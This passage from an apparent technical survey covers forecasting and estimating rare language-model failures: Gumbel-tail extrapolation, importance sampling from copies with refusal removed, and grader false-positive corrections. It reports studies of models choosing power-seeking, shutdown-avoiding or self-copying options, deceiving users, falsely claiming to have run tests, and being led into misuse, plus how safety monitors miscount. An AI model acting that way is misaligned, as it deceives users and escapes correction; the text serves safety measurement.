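| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5% |

With the sign as printed, the formula gives 99% for the last row and 97% even for the first row, where we started from 0.01%.

The three forecasts follow from Q(n). The worst-query risk for n prompts is Q(n) converted back to a probability. The behavior frequency is 1/n for the n that makes that probability equal to τ. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary prompts from the test results and rarer ones from the fitted line.

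### How accurate the forecasts were

The misuse experiments tested whether a model would reveal how to make or handle 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Jones and colleagues fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts, then compared its forecast with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

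Their baseline fits a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolates from it. They call it log-normal, after the distribution it implies for −log p. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
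| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts improved with larger tests. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment, 86% came within a factor of ten.

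Many of the misses also concern negligible risks. For speed, most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a model can compute without generating any replies. These probabilities went down to about 10⁻⁴⁰, and at that level a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 makes no practical difference.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk.

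*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* attributes some of this caution to the fitting procedure. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, a line fitted to ten points in this way rises too fast on average. For a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast matches the worst case we would expect from a deployment 4.6 times that size. The paper derives corrections that remove this bias, though a developer might prefer to keep it because it makes forecasts more cautious.

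The experiment on misaligned actions used 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model before users arrive. Each told Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) to act as an assistant in some field, such as sales or medicine. The model then answered 107 two-option questions, 41 about seeking power and the rest about avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For one question, the model had to say whether it would rather analyze a government agency's existing policies or write new ones. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

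Here the worst-query forecasts were off by 0.05 in probability on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, and 24% of them were too low. The error rose to 0.14, not far below the baseline's 0.18, when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods had nearly equal errors (0.07 for Gumbel-tail and 0.06 for log-normal). They caution that multiple-choice answers might not reflect how a model responds to open-ended prompts.

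A smaller experiment measured more directly how often a model gives out dangerous information. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 misuse prompts and counted how many contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test prompt. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

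Sampling can create a false tail, though. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 1%, and we estimate each from 100 replies. By luck alone, the highest estimate will usually be 5% or more, and the line will rise from there. The comparison with deployment would not reveal the problem, because Jones and colleagues estimated the deployment probabilities by the same kind of sampling.

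### Triggers that the test never contains

The method fails most seriously when the test contains none of the worst kind of prompt. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one prompt in 50,000 also contains a phrase that always triggers the behavior. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the forecast for a million prompts stays at about 5%. The true worst-query risk is almost certainly 100%, since we would expect 20 of the million prompts to contain the phrase. The second model from the start of this section is an extreme case, because its test scores would almost certainly all be minus infinity and there would be no line to fit.

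Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tested how much this matters using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It defined the risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models in the study, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. For each model, at the deployment size where its forecasts were furthest too low, the median shortfall was between a factor of 5 and 246, with no clear trend with model size.

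That is the strongest evidence so far against relying on the method, but it is fairly narrow. It covers one behavior and one collection of prompts, and its 44 test prompts are less than half the number in the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. The forecasts can also be too high. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, they were too high on average for four of five other measures, including reply length, probably because some of these scores level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising.

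A better forecasting formula will not help if a model's scores on common prompts carry no information about its scores on rare ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proposes changing the model instead. The method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trains the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and made leaks far rarer.

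Natural prompts were harder, and the first training runs on WildChat produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it may not help with triggers that nobody thought to include.

### How far the line can stretch

Ten points are not many for a forecast that extrapolates a thousandfold. In the worked example, if we had measured the 1-in-1,000 prompt at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, with the other point unchanged, the forecast for the 1-in-a-million prompt would rise from 5% to 15%. If we had measured it at 0.05%, the forecast would fall to 1.4%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts over many test sets halved their error for behavior frequency, but a developer with enough prompts for many test sets could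 instead run one larger test. The method gives no margin of error, which they list as future work.

The forecast is also specific to the source of the prompts. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's own randomness. A result from Jones and colleagues is consistent with this. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts to attack a target model, the worst-query risk rose faster with the number of prompts than when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote prompts to attack the same target.

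A forecast from one set of prompts may not hold for another, even a similar one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proves that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage so that they resemble those in deployment. This is sensible for ordinary requests but works less well once attackers adapt or the traffic changes.

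Trying the same prompts more times is a different kind of scaling from testing more prompts. If an attacker tries each prompt k times, the average chance of at least one success depends heavily on the prompts with the lowest p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this average follows a power law in k only if the distribution of p also follows a power law near zero. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to predict the average from only 1 to 100 samples per prompt. The Gumbel-tail line cannot predict it because that line describes the prompts with the highest p.

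Angell and colleagues raise the more practical objection that the probability of one handwritten sentence is a poor stand-in for the probability of harm. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm directly, and found that results from 30% of their paraphrased requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This supports the general approach but hardly tests extrapolation, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set and the split was random, so most requests probably had paraphrases in both sets.

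Nobody has published a check of these forecasts at the scale of a real service. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated for worst-query risk were 900 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion is a million-fold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale, because on a logarithmic plot the line extends only a little further. But a billion prompts could include many more kinds of rare trigger, which the line doesn't account for. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that all of them rest on assumptions and that their accuracy is extremely difficult to evaluate in practice.

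## Generating rare outputs deliberately and correcting for it

A developer can also alter the model so that a rare misbehavior becomes common, then calculate how often the original model would produce it. Unlike fitting a line to common cases, this produces actual examples of the behavior. Statisticians call the correction importance sampling and used it on rare events long before language models existed.

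### Sampling from the wrong distribution

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes reply y to a given prompt, and let μ be the total probability of all replies that show the behavior. Plain sampling draws replies from p and counts. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution, q, such as the same model with its safeguards weakened, and gives each reply a weight:

w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

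If q produces a certain reply once in ten samples and p would produce it once in a million, that reply's weight is 0.00001. To estimate μ, we add up the weights of the replies that show the behavior and divide by N, the total number of replies drawn.

The estimate is right on average because q cancels out. Let h(y) be 1 if reply y shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Each reply turns up with probability q(y) and contributes w(y)h(y), so the expected contribution is

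Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y) = Σ p(y) × h(y) = μ

The only condition is that q gives at least some chance to every misbehaving reply that p could write. (The same correction works when reviewers oversample suspicious conversations from an existing log.)

Suppose μ is one in a million, and 10% of the samples from q show the behavior. A thousand samples then contain about 100 events. If their average weight is 0.00001, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need 100 million replies to collect as many events. But the two sets of 100 events are equally informative only if the weights are nearly equal.

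### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

Suppose the behavior is a false claim to have run a software test. The model may either just write that the tests passed or invent a page of test output, and each has a probability of one in 2 million. The bare claim appears in 10% of samples from q, but invented output appears in only one in 100,000.

In 99% of runs of 1,000 samples, no invented output appears. Those runs contain about 100 bare claims with a weight of 0.000005 each, so the estimated rate is one in 2 million, half the true value. In the other 1% of runs, a page of invented output appears with a weight of 0.05, and the estimate is about 50 times the true rate. The estimates average to exactly the true rate over all runs, but a developer who does only one run doesn't benefit from that averaging.

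Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into a part that comes from having few events and a part that comes from unequal weights. Their formula amounts to

(relative standard error)² = (1 − r + V)/(Nr)

where r is the share of q's samples that show the behavior, and V is the variance of the events' weights divided by the square of their mean. With r = 10%, N = 1,000 and equal weights, V is zero and the error is 9.5%. In the example with two kinds of false claim, V is about 2,500 and the true error is 500%. A typical run would contain 100 identical weights, though, so an analyst would calculate 9.5% and see nothing wrong. As Yang and colleagues point out, the cases with the largest weights are the ones that q rarely produces, so a check on the observed weights can't show that q has covered everything.

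Long replies make this worse. Because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the weight of a reply is the product of the p/q ratios at all its tokens. If the ratio were 1.1 at every token, a reply of 100 tokens would have a weight of about 14,000. A good q therefore makes the behavior far more likely while barely changing most of the text.

### Searching for prompts that trigger a rare answer

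Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They asked what share of random prompts would make a model answer with one particular token. Their models always picked the highest-scoring next token, so only the prompts were random.

The prompts were strings of tokens drawn independently from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish text and Python code. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts per source to learn the true rates, and chose target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

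Two of the methods use importance sampling with altered prompts. The first treats each position in the prompt separately, calculating which tokens tend to raise the target's score there and making those tokens more common. The second takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time and favoring replacements that raise the score, so it can also find tokens that raise the score in combination.

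On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48 and the position-by-position method had 1.92. Giving every target the same estimate, which is about as good as plain sampling could do here, had a loss of 2.62. The improvement is real but modest, since an estimate too low by a factor of 3.8 has a loss of about 1.48 and one too low by a factor of 5.3 has a loss of about 2.62.

Importance sampling also fails if the search finds no prompt that produces the behavior, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search would find an input that produces a particular code, but it is easy to estimate how often that code appears by treating the codes as random.

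For such cases they proposed activation extrapolation, which estimates the rate without finding a single example. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The main version works in four steps:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 ordinary prompts and record its final activations for each.
2. Split each set of activations into a part along one direction that matters for the target token and a part containing everything else.
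3. Combine every part of one kind with every part of the other, which gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
4. Calculate the share of these sets that would make the model output the target.

This method treats the two parts as statistically independent, though they are not quite. Its loss on the four-layer model was 2.16, worse than either form of importance sampling. Using many more samples reduced the loss only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption limited the method's accuracy. A simpler version, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, had a loss of 2.48, little better than the constant guess.

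All these losses make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known true rates, which a developer facing an unknown rate can't do. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods without this adjustment. They found that importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest targets, while activation extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method also uses activations, but it breaks the rare event into stages. If one in ten of the cases reaching each of six stages passes it, one in a million passes them all, and each stage's pass rate is high enough to measure. When they penalized high and low estimates about equally, their method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer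 models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalized low estimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate.

Importance sampling is also difficult to apply to real prompts because the weight requires the exact probability of each prompt under normal use. This probability is easy to calculate when tokens are drawn independently, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a given request. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the prompts with a second language model, which would supply the probabilities, but the estimate would then apply to that model's prompts rather than to real users' prompts.

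### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping the prompt fixed and estimating how often the model's reply would be harmful. Their q is an unsafe version of the model under test. To build it for harmful requests, they average the model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the activations while the model generates its reply.

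The unsafe version may then differ so much from the original that the weights become very unequal. To bring it closer, they can blend its token probabilities with the original model's at every step. They can also let it write only the first few tokens before the original model takes over, after which every further ratio is exactly 1. They try many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and use the best one for all of them.

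One experiment tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with counts from 10,000 plain ones. Another tested two models for flattery and invented facts on leading but harmless questions, such as one about the mating habits of a nonexistent tree octopus. Overall, importance sampling matched the plain counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

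The comparison provides little evidence about rates much below that. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 plain replies contain no event, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with a count of zero. If one event does appear, the plain count gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. There is therefore no direct check on their estimate of about 1 in 8 million for Llama's reply to a request about xenophobia, or on an estimate of 5 in a trillion for another model and request.

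Grading errors can also greatly inflate the estimate. Ordinary refusals have an average weight of at least 1, because the unsafe version refuses less often than the original. If the grader wrongly flags one such refusal in 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times a true rate of one in a million.

Yang and colleagues noted that tuning the unsafe version requires examples of the behavior, which are hard to get when the behavior is very rare. They instead train a copy of the model to make the behavior more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original. The training signal can be something that merely accompanies the behavior. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, for example, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command.

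They tested the method on events whose true rates they could calculate, such as whether a given token appears anywhere in a short text by GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. For rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The gains were much smaller for events that required three tokens, at most 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common of the ordered events, training made the method about 60 times less efficient than plain sampling.

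### Rewriting one reply many times

Physicists who simulate molecules have a similar problem, since the events they care about may almost never happen in an ordinary simulation. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted one of their solutions, which belongs to a family called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from one complete reply, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. The algorithm then keeps or rejects the new version according to a score φ, such as how difficult the text is to read. Over many rewrites, the replies follow the distribution

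p_λ(y) ∝ e^(−λφ(y)) × p(y)

A negative λ favors high scores, and making it more negative pushes the replies further into the rare range. In an example from a July 2026 talk by Dorman and colleagues, the algorithm always accepts a rewrite that raises the score, but accepts one that lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91 with probability 0.87. Sometimes accepting a lower score keeps the process from getting stuck and makes it possible to calculate the weights. The method samples at a series of λ values, then combines all the samples into one estimate for the original model.

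The test model was TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. It continued a single opening about a rhinoceros for up to 100 tokens, and the unwanted behavior was text with a high reading age. The replies with extreme scores were often highly repetitive. One repeated "ru" dozens of times, which the readability formula scores as difficult because it forms one long "word". A readability score is a poor stand-in for danger, but the example shows that generating rare outputs lets a developer read them and see what the score actually picked out.

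The talk reported probabilities as low as 1 in 100 trillion from about a million samples, a 100-million-fold improvement over plain sampling. No independent count exists at such low rates. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly 100%, and they say these probably have the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later ran the method on events with known rates, using slightly more computing than they gave their own method. It estimated moderately rare events accurately but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, but theirs is the only one of these checks with a known answer.

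The rewriting method also needs a score that rises gradually as a reply gets closer to the behavior. Readability can be scored this way, but Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that a true-or-false outcome, such as whether the model deleted the database, would need a smoother substitute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) likewise samples from the original model, but shifts the sampling budget toward promising partial replies as the model writes them.

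### Extrapolating from a less safe model

The method from Pernice and Aranguri starts with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with the refusal direction removed. Before choosing a token, each model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The method mixes the two models' logits in proportions set by α, where α = 0 is the unsafe copy and α = 1 is the original. It measures how often each of several mixtures complies with a harmful request, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate without importance weights.

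Suppose the mixture complies 40% of the time at α = 0.3 and 4% of the time at α = 0.45. The rate falls tenfold with every 0.15, so the line reaches about 1 in 116,000 at α = 1. If we had seen three compliant replies in 100 instead of four at α = 0.45, the forecast would have been about 1 in 440,000. The actual procedure fits more than two points when it can, which makes its forecasts steadier than in this example. But with 100 replies per mixture, it can't observe a nonzero rate below 1%, so a forecast for a very rare event relies mostly on extrapolation. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings.

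Pernice and Aranguri report needing up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling, but this figure measures how well their method sorts prompts. The task was to pick out, from harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. A method could sort the prompts perfectly even if its forecasts were all 100 times too high, so the figure isn't comparable with the 10-to-20-fold gain of Angell and colleagues, which concerns the rates themselves. Pernice and Aranguri also found that their method beat importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples from the fully unsafe copy, without the blending and switching that bring q closer to the original.

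### What each method estimates

| Study | Rate estimated | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Share of random prompts that give one answer | Model parameters | Single tokens, models of 1 to 4 layers |
| Angell and colleagues | Share of replies to one prompt | Model parameters and token probabilities | Single replies, five open models |
| Dorman and colleagues | Share of replies to one prompt | Ability to have the model continue a partial reply | Short stories, one very small model |
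| Pernice and Aranguri | Share of replies to one prompt | Logits from the model and a less safe copy | Single replies, one small open model |

A developer usually wants the base rate in production traffic, which depends on both prompts and replies. One way to estimate it is to draw prompts at random from real traffic, estimate the rate for each, and average the results. Sampling 1,000 replies to each of 10,000 prompts requires 10 million replies. However precise each estimate is, the sample can still miss rare prompts that trigger the behavior. A Gumbel-tail forecast could also use the per-prompt rates.

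None of the four studies tested an agent on a multi-step task. In principle, importance sampling extends easily to agents. The weight depends only on the tokens the model wrote, not on the results of tool calls, because a given command has the same chance of producing a given result whichever model issued it. Angell and colleagues write out the equivalent formula for conversations with a simulated user, but tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

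Length is the main obstacle. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens and the p/q ratio is just 1.001 at each, the weight is about 5 × 10²¹. Switching back to the original model after a short unsafe stretch would limit the weights, but it requires knowing where in the task to put that stretch. It's also unclear which unsafe model to use. Removing the refusal direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, but refusal may play no part when an agent carelessly deletes a database. Pernice and Aranguri suggest extending their method to multi-turn tests by measuring how often a whole test fails for each mixture. This would avoid the weights but would still require choosing a less safe model.

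All of these methods also require someone to define the behavior in advance, as a target token, a score or an instruction to a grader, so they can't estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has thought to define. If a developer thinks of a new failure later, a grader can relabel the stored samples, and their weights will still be valid. But the developer chose q to produce the old failure, so the new one may appear only in a few samples with very large weights, or not at all.

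## False alarms when the behavior is rarer than the classifier's errors

Suppose a model deceives its user in 10 out of 10 million conversations, and a grader reads every conversation. The grader has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10 deceptions. Its false-positive rate is only 0.1%, but that means it also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,990 conversations. Of the roughly 10,009 flags, 9 are correct.

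A randomly chosen flagged conversation has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a deception. The flag is strong evidence, since it raises the chance about 900-fold, but the chance is still small because it was only one in a million before the flag.

### Precision and the false-positive floor

The same calculation works for any grader. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. True flags make up a share pr of all conversations and false flags a share (1 − p)f, so

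precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

For a rare behavior, 1 − p is almost 1, so there are about pr/f true flags for every false one. Half of the flags are true when f is about equal to pr. For a one-in-a-million behavior and 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.9 in a million, about 1,100 times lower than this grader's. Catching every deception would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would double it.

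For a given grader, most flags are errors when the behavior's base rate is below about f/r, which is the grader's false-positive floor. Here the floor is 0.1% divided by 90%, or about 1 in 900. The table shows what the grader would flag in 10 million conversations at different base rates.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
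| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Far below the floor, the total number of flags carries almost no information about the behavior. Between the last two rows, the behavior becomes ten times rarer, but the total falls by less than 1%. The total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 100. Even a developer who knew exactly how many flags to expect would need to see about 200 extra before concluding that anything had changed, and by then the behavior would be more than 20 times as common.

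### The same problem in computer security and medicine

Security researchers met this problem when they built software to detect break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office network that logs a million records a day. If there were two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, the base rate would be 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector flagged all of those records and only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, just 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, so Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems.

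Axelsson also considered how operators respond to false alarms. Studies in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, but security staff seem unlikely to be more patient. A reviewer facing 10,009 flags with 9 true cases among them has a much harder job, because more than 99.9% of the flags are false.

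The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson works through the case of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, as in OpenAI's comparison with medical screening. Even if the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

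The parallel with medicine is imperfect because a doctor usually knows from other studies how common the disease is. A developer often runs the grader to find out how common the behavior is, and so has no base rate to put into the formula.

### Error rates on real traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags deception, such as claiming to have done work it hadn't done. In conversations representative of production traffic, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of replies by the older model o3 and 2.1% of replies by gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, its precision was 81% and its recall 84%.

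Precision depends on the mix of cases, so the 81% can't be assumed to hold for flags in real traffic. If half of the dataset's conversations had been deceptive, these figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. But the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's real replies, so its false-positive rate on them can't have been higher than that. Either deceptive conversations made up less than about 10% of the dataset, or its harmless conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones. OpenAI didn't publish the mix or the false-positive rate.

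Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* directly reports false-positive rates for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. A later version wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, 100 million harmless queries would produce 50,000 wrong refusals, which may be acceptable if the goal is to block dangerous queries. Counting dangerous queries requires greater accuracy. If recall were 90%, most refusals would be errors when fewer than about 1 in 1,800 queries were real weapons requests.

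Some graders have far higher error rates on real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests apart from real use. It recognized at least 98.9% of the cases in every group of tests, but also classified 5.38% of 300,000 real conversations as tests. Many of those conversations came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. If one conversation in 1,000 really were a test, fewer than 2% of GPT-5.2's flags would be correct.

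These false positives come from particular kinds of harmless conversation, so the false-positive rate changes when those become more or less common. OpenAI traced one poor safety score for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text with disallowed content, a use its policies permit. Some false positives occur because the classifier applies a broader definition than the test intends. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a review of errors by a scheming monitor, which often flagged behavior that was suspicious in a broad sense but wasn't the failure the test was meant to count.

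Many harmful behaviors have published rates so low that small grader errors matter a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that graders would label 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol as harassment, and warns that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. At least half of those labels would be right only if the graders wrongly flagged no more than about 4.3 of every 100,000 harmless replies. Confirming a false-positive rate that low would take about 70,000 harmless replies with no false flags, by the rule of three.

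Williams and colleagues similarly measured a rate of 3.7 in 100,000 for unsafe replies about self-harm in GPT-5.4's traffic. A false-positive rate of 1 in 27,000 would produce that figure even if no such replies existed. They describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. They used the same graders for their forecasts and the production rates, so a close match between the two doesn't show that either is close to the true rate.

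### Correcting the count for known errors

If we know a grader's error rates, we can work backward from its flags to the base rate. The derivation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation, starts with the flag rate g, the share of all conversations that the grader flags:

g = rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p

Solving for p gives

p = (g − f)/(r − f)

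or, in words, (flag rate − false-positive rate)/(recall − false-positive rate). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The subtraction on top removes the expected false flags, and the division makes up for the missed cases.

In the earlier example of false claims about software tests, a grader with 80% recall and a 2.02% false-positive rate flagged 28 of 1,000 replies. The correction gives (2.8% − 2.02%)/(80% − 2.02%), or 1%, which matches the 10 false claims actually in the sample.

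OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking replies as deceptive, with 84% recall, but OpenAI did not publish the monitor's false-positive rate. The corrected share of deceptive replies depends heavily on that rate. The share is 2.5% if the false-positive rate was zero, 1.3% if it was 1%, and 0.12% if it was 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade other models. It estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, which contains cases labeled by both people and the grader. In simulations with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, confidence intervals based on the raw flag rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

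The correction also suits rare behaviors, for which a random calibration set would contain almost no true cases and developers have to add some deliberately. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of true cases differs between the calibration set and the traffic, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, adds the average difference between human and grader labels to the raw flag rate. It can be more precise, but it becomes biased when the shares of true cases differ.

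### When the correction fails

Suppose the developer used 100,000 harmless cases to estimate the false-positive rate of the grader that produced 10,009 flags. We would expect 100 false flags among those cases, with a standard deviation of 10. If the developer saw 90, the corrected estimate of the base rate would be 112 in a million, over 100 times too high. If it saw 110, the estimate would be −110 in a million.

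Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, it is

variance = [g(1 − g)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of conversations the grader labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and true cases in the calibration set. The three terms come from chance variation in the flags, the estimate of the false-positive rate and the estimate of recall.

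With m₀ = 100,000, the 95% margin of error is about ±220 in a million, almost all of it from the second term, while the true rate is 1 in a million. Reducing the margin to 1 in a million would take about 9.5 billion harmless calibration cases and the same number of conversations in the main count. The third term hardly matters because p² is so small. If the true recall were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be off by only about a tenth.

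Lee and colleagues did not simulate this situation, since the lowest nonzero rate they tried was 5%, but their formulas show when it would be better not to use the grader at all. For a grader with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, if the base rate is below about 1 in 700, having people label a random sample of conversations would give a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to calibrate the grader.

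Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, to check whether to trust a corrected estimate. J is the denominator of the correction, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator by a factor of 1/J. The check is sensible for ordinary benchmark scores, but it would miss the problem here. The grader in our example has an excellent J of 0.9, and its corrected estimate is still useless because the behavior is so rare.

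Fiedler also shows that a grader's error rates can depend on which model's answers it is grading. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores can reverse their order, and in the case study it produced a confident answer in the wrong direction. A developer can't assume that error rates measured on an old model's replies will hold for a new model's.

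### Estimating what the grader missed

We can estimate the false-positive rate by reading flagged conversations, but recall is harder to estimate because the missed cases are among the unflagged ones. In the opening example, one deception remains among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations. To collect 100 true cases without a detector, people would have to read about 100 million conversations, and even then the margin of error on a 90% recall would be about 6 percentage points.

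Developers therefore measure recall on cases they have already caught or synthetic cases they wrote themselves. Cases the same grader caught can't be used, because its recall on them is 100% by construction. Cases users reported are better, but users report only what they notice. Synthetic cases cover only what their writers thought of and may be more obvious than real ones.

OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that only synthetic tests have ever triggered it. The absence of real flags is good news if the monitor would recognize a real plan, but there is no real example to test it on.

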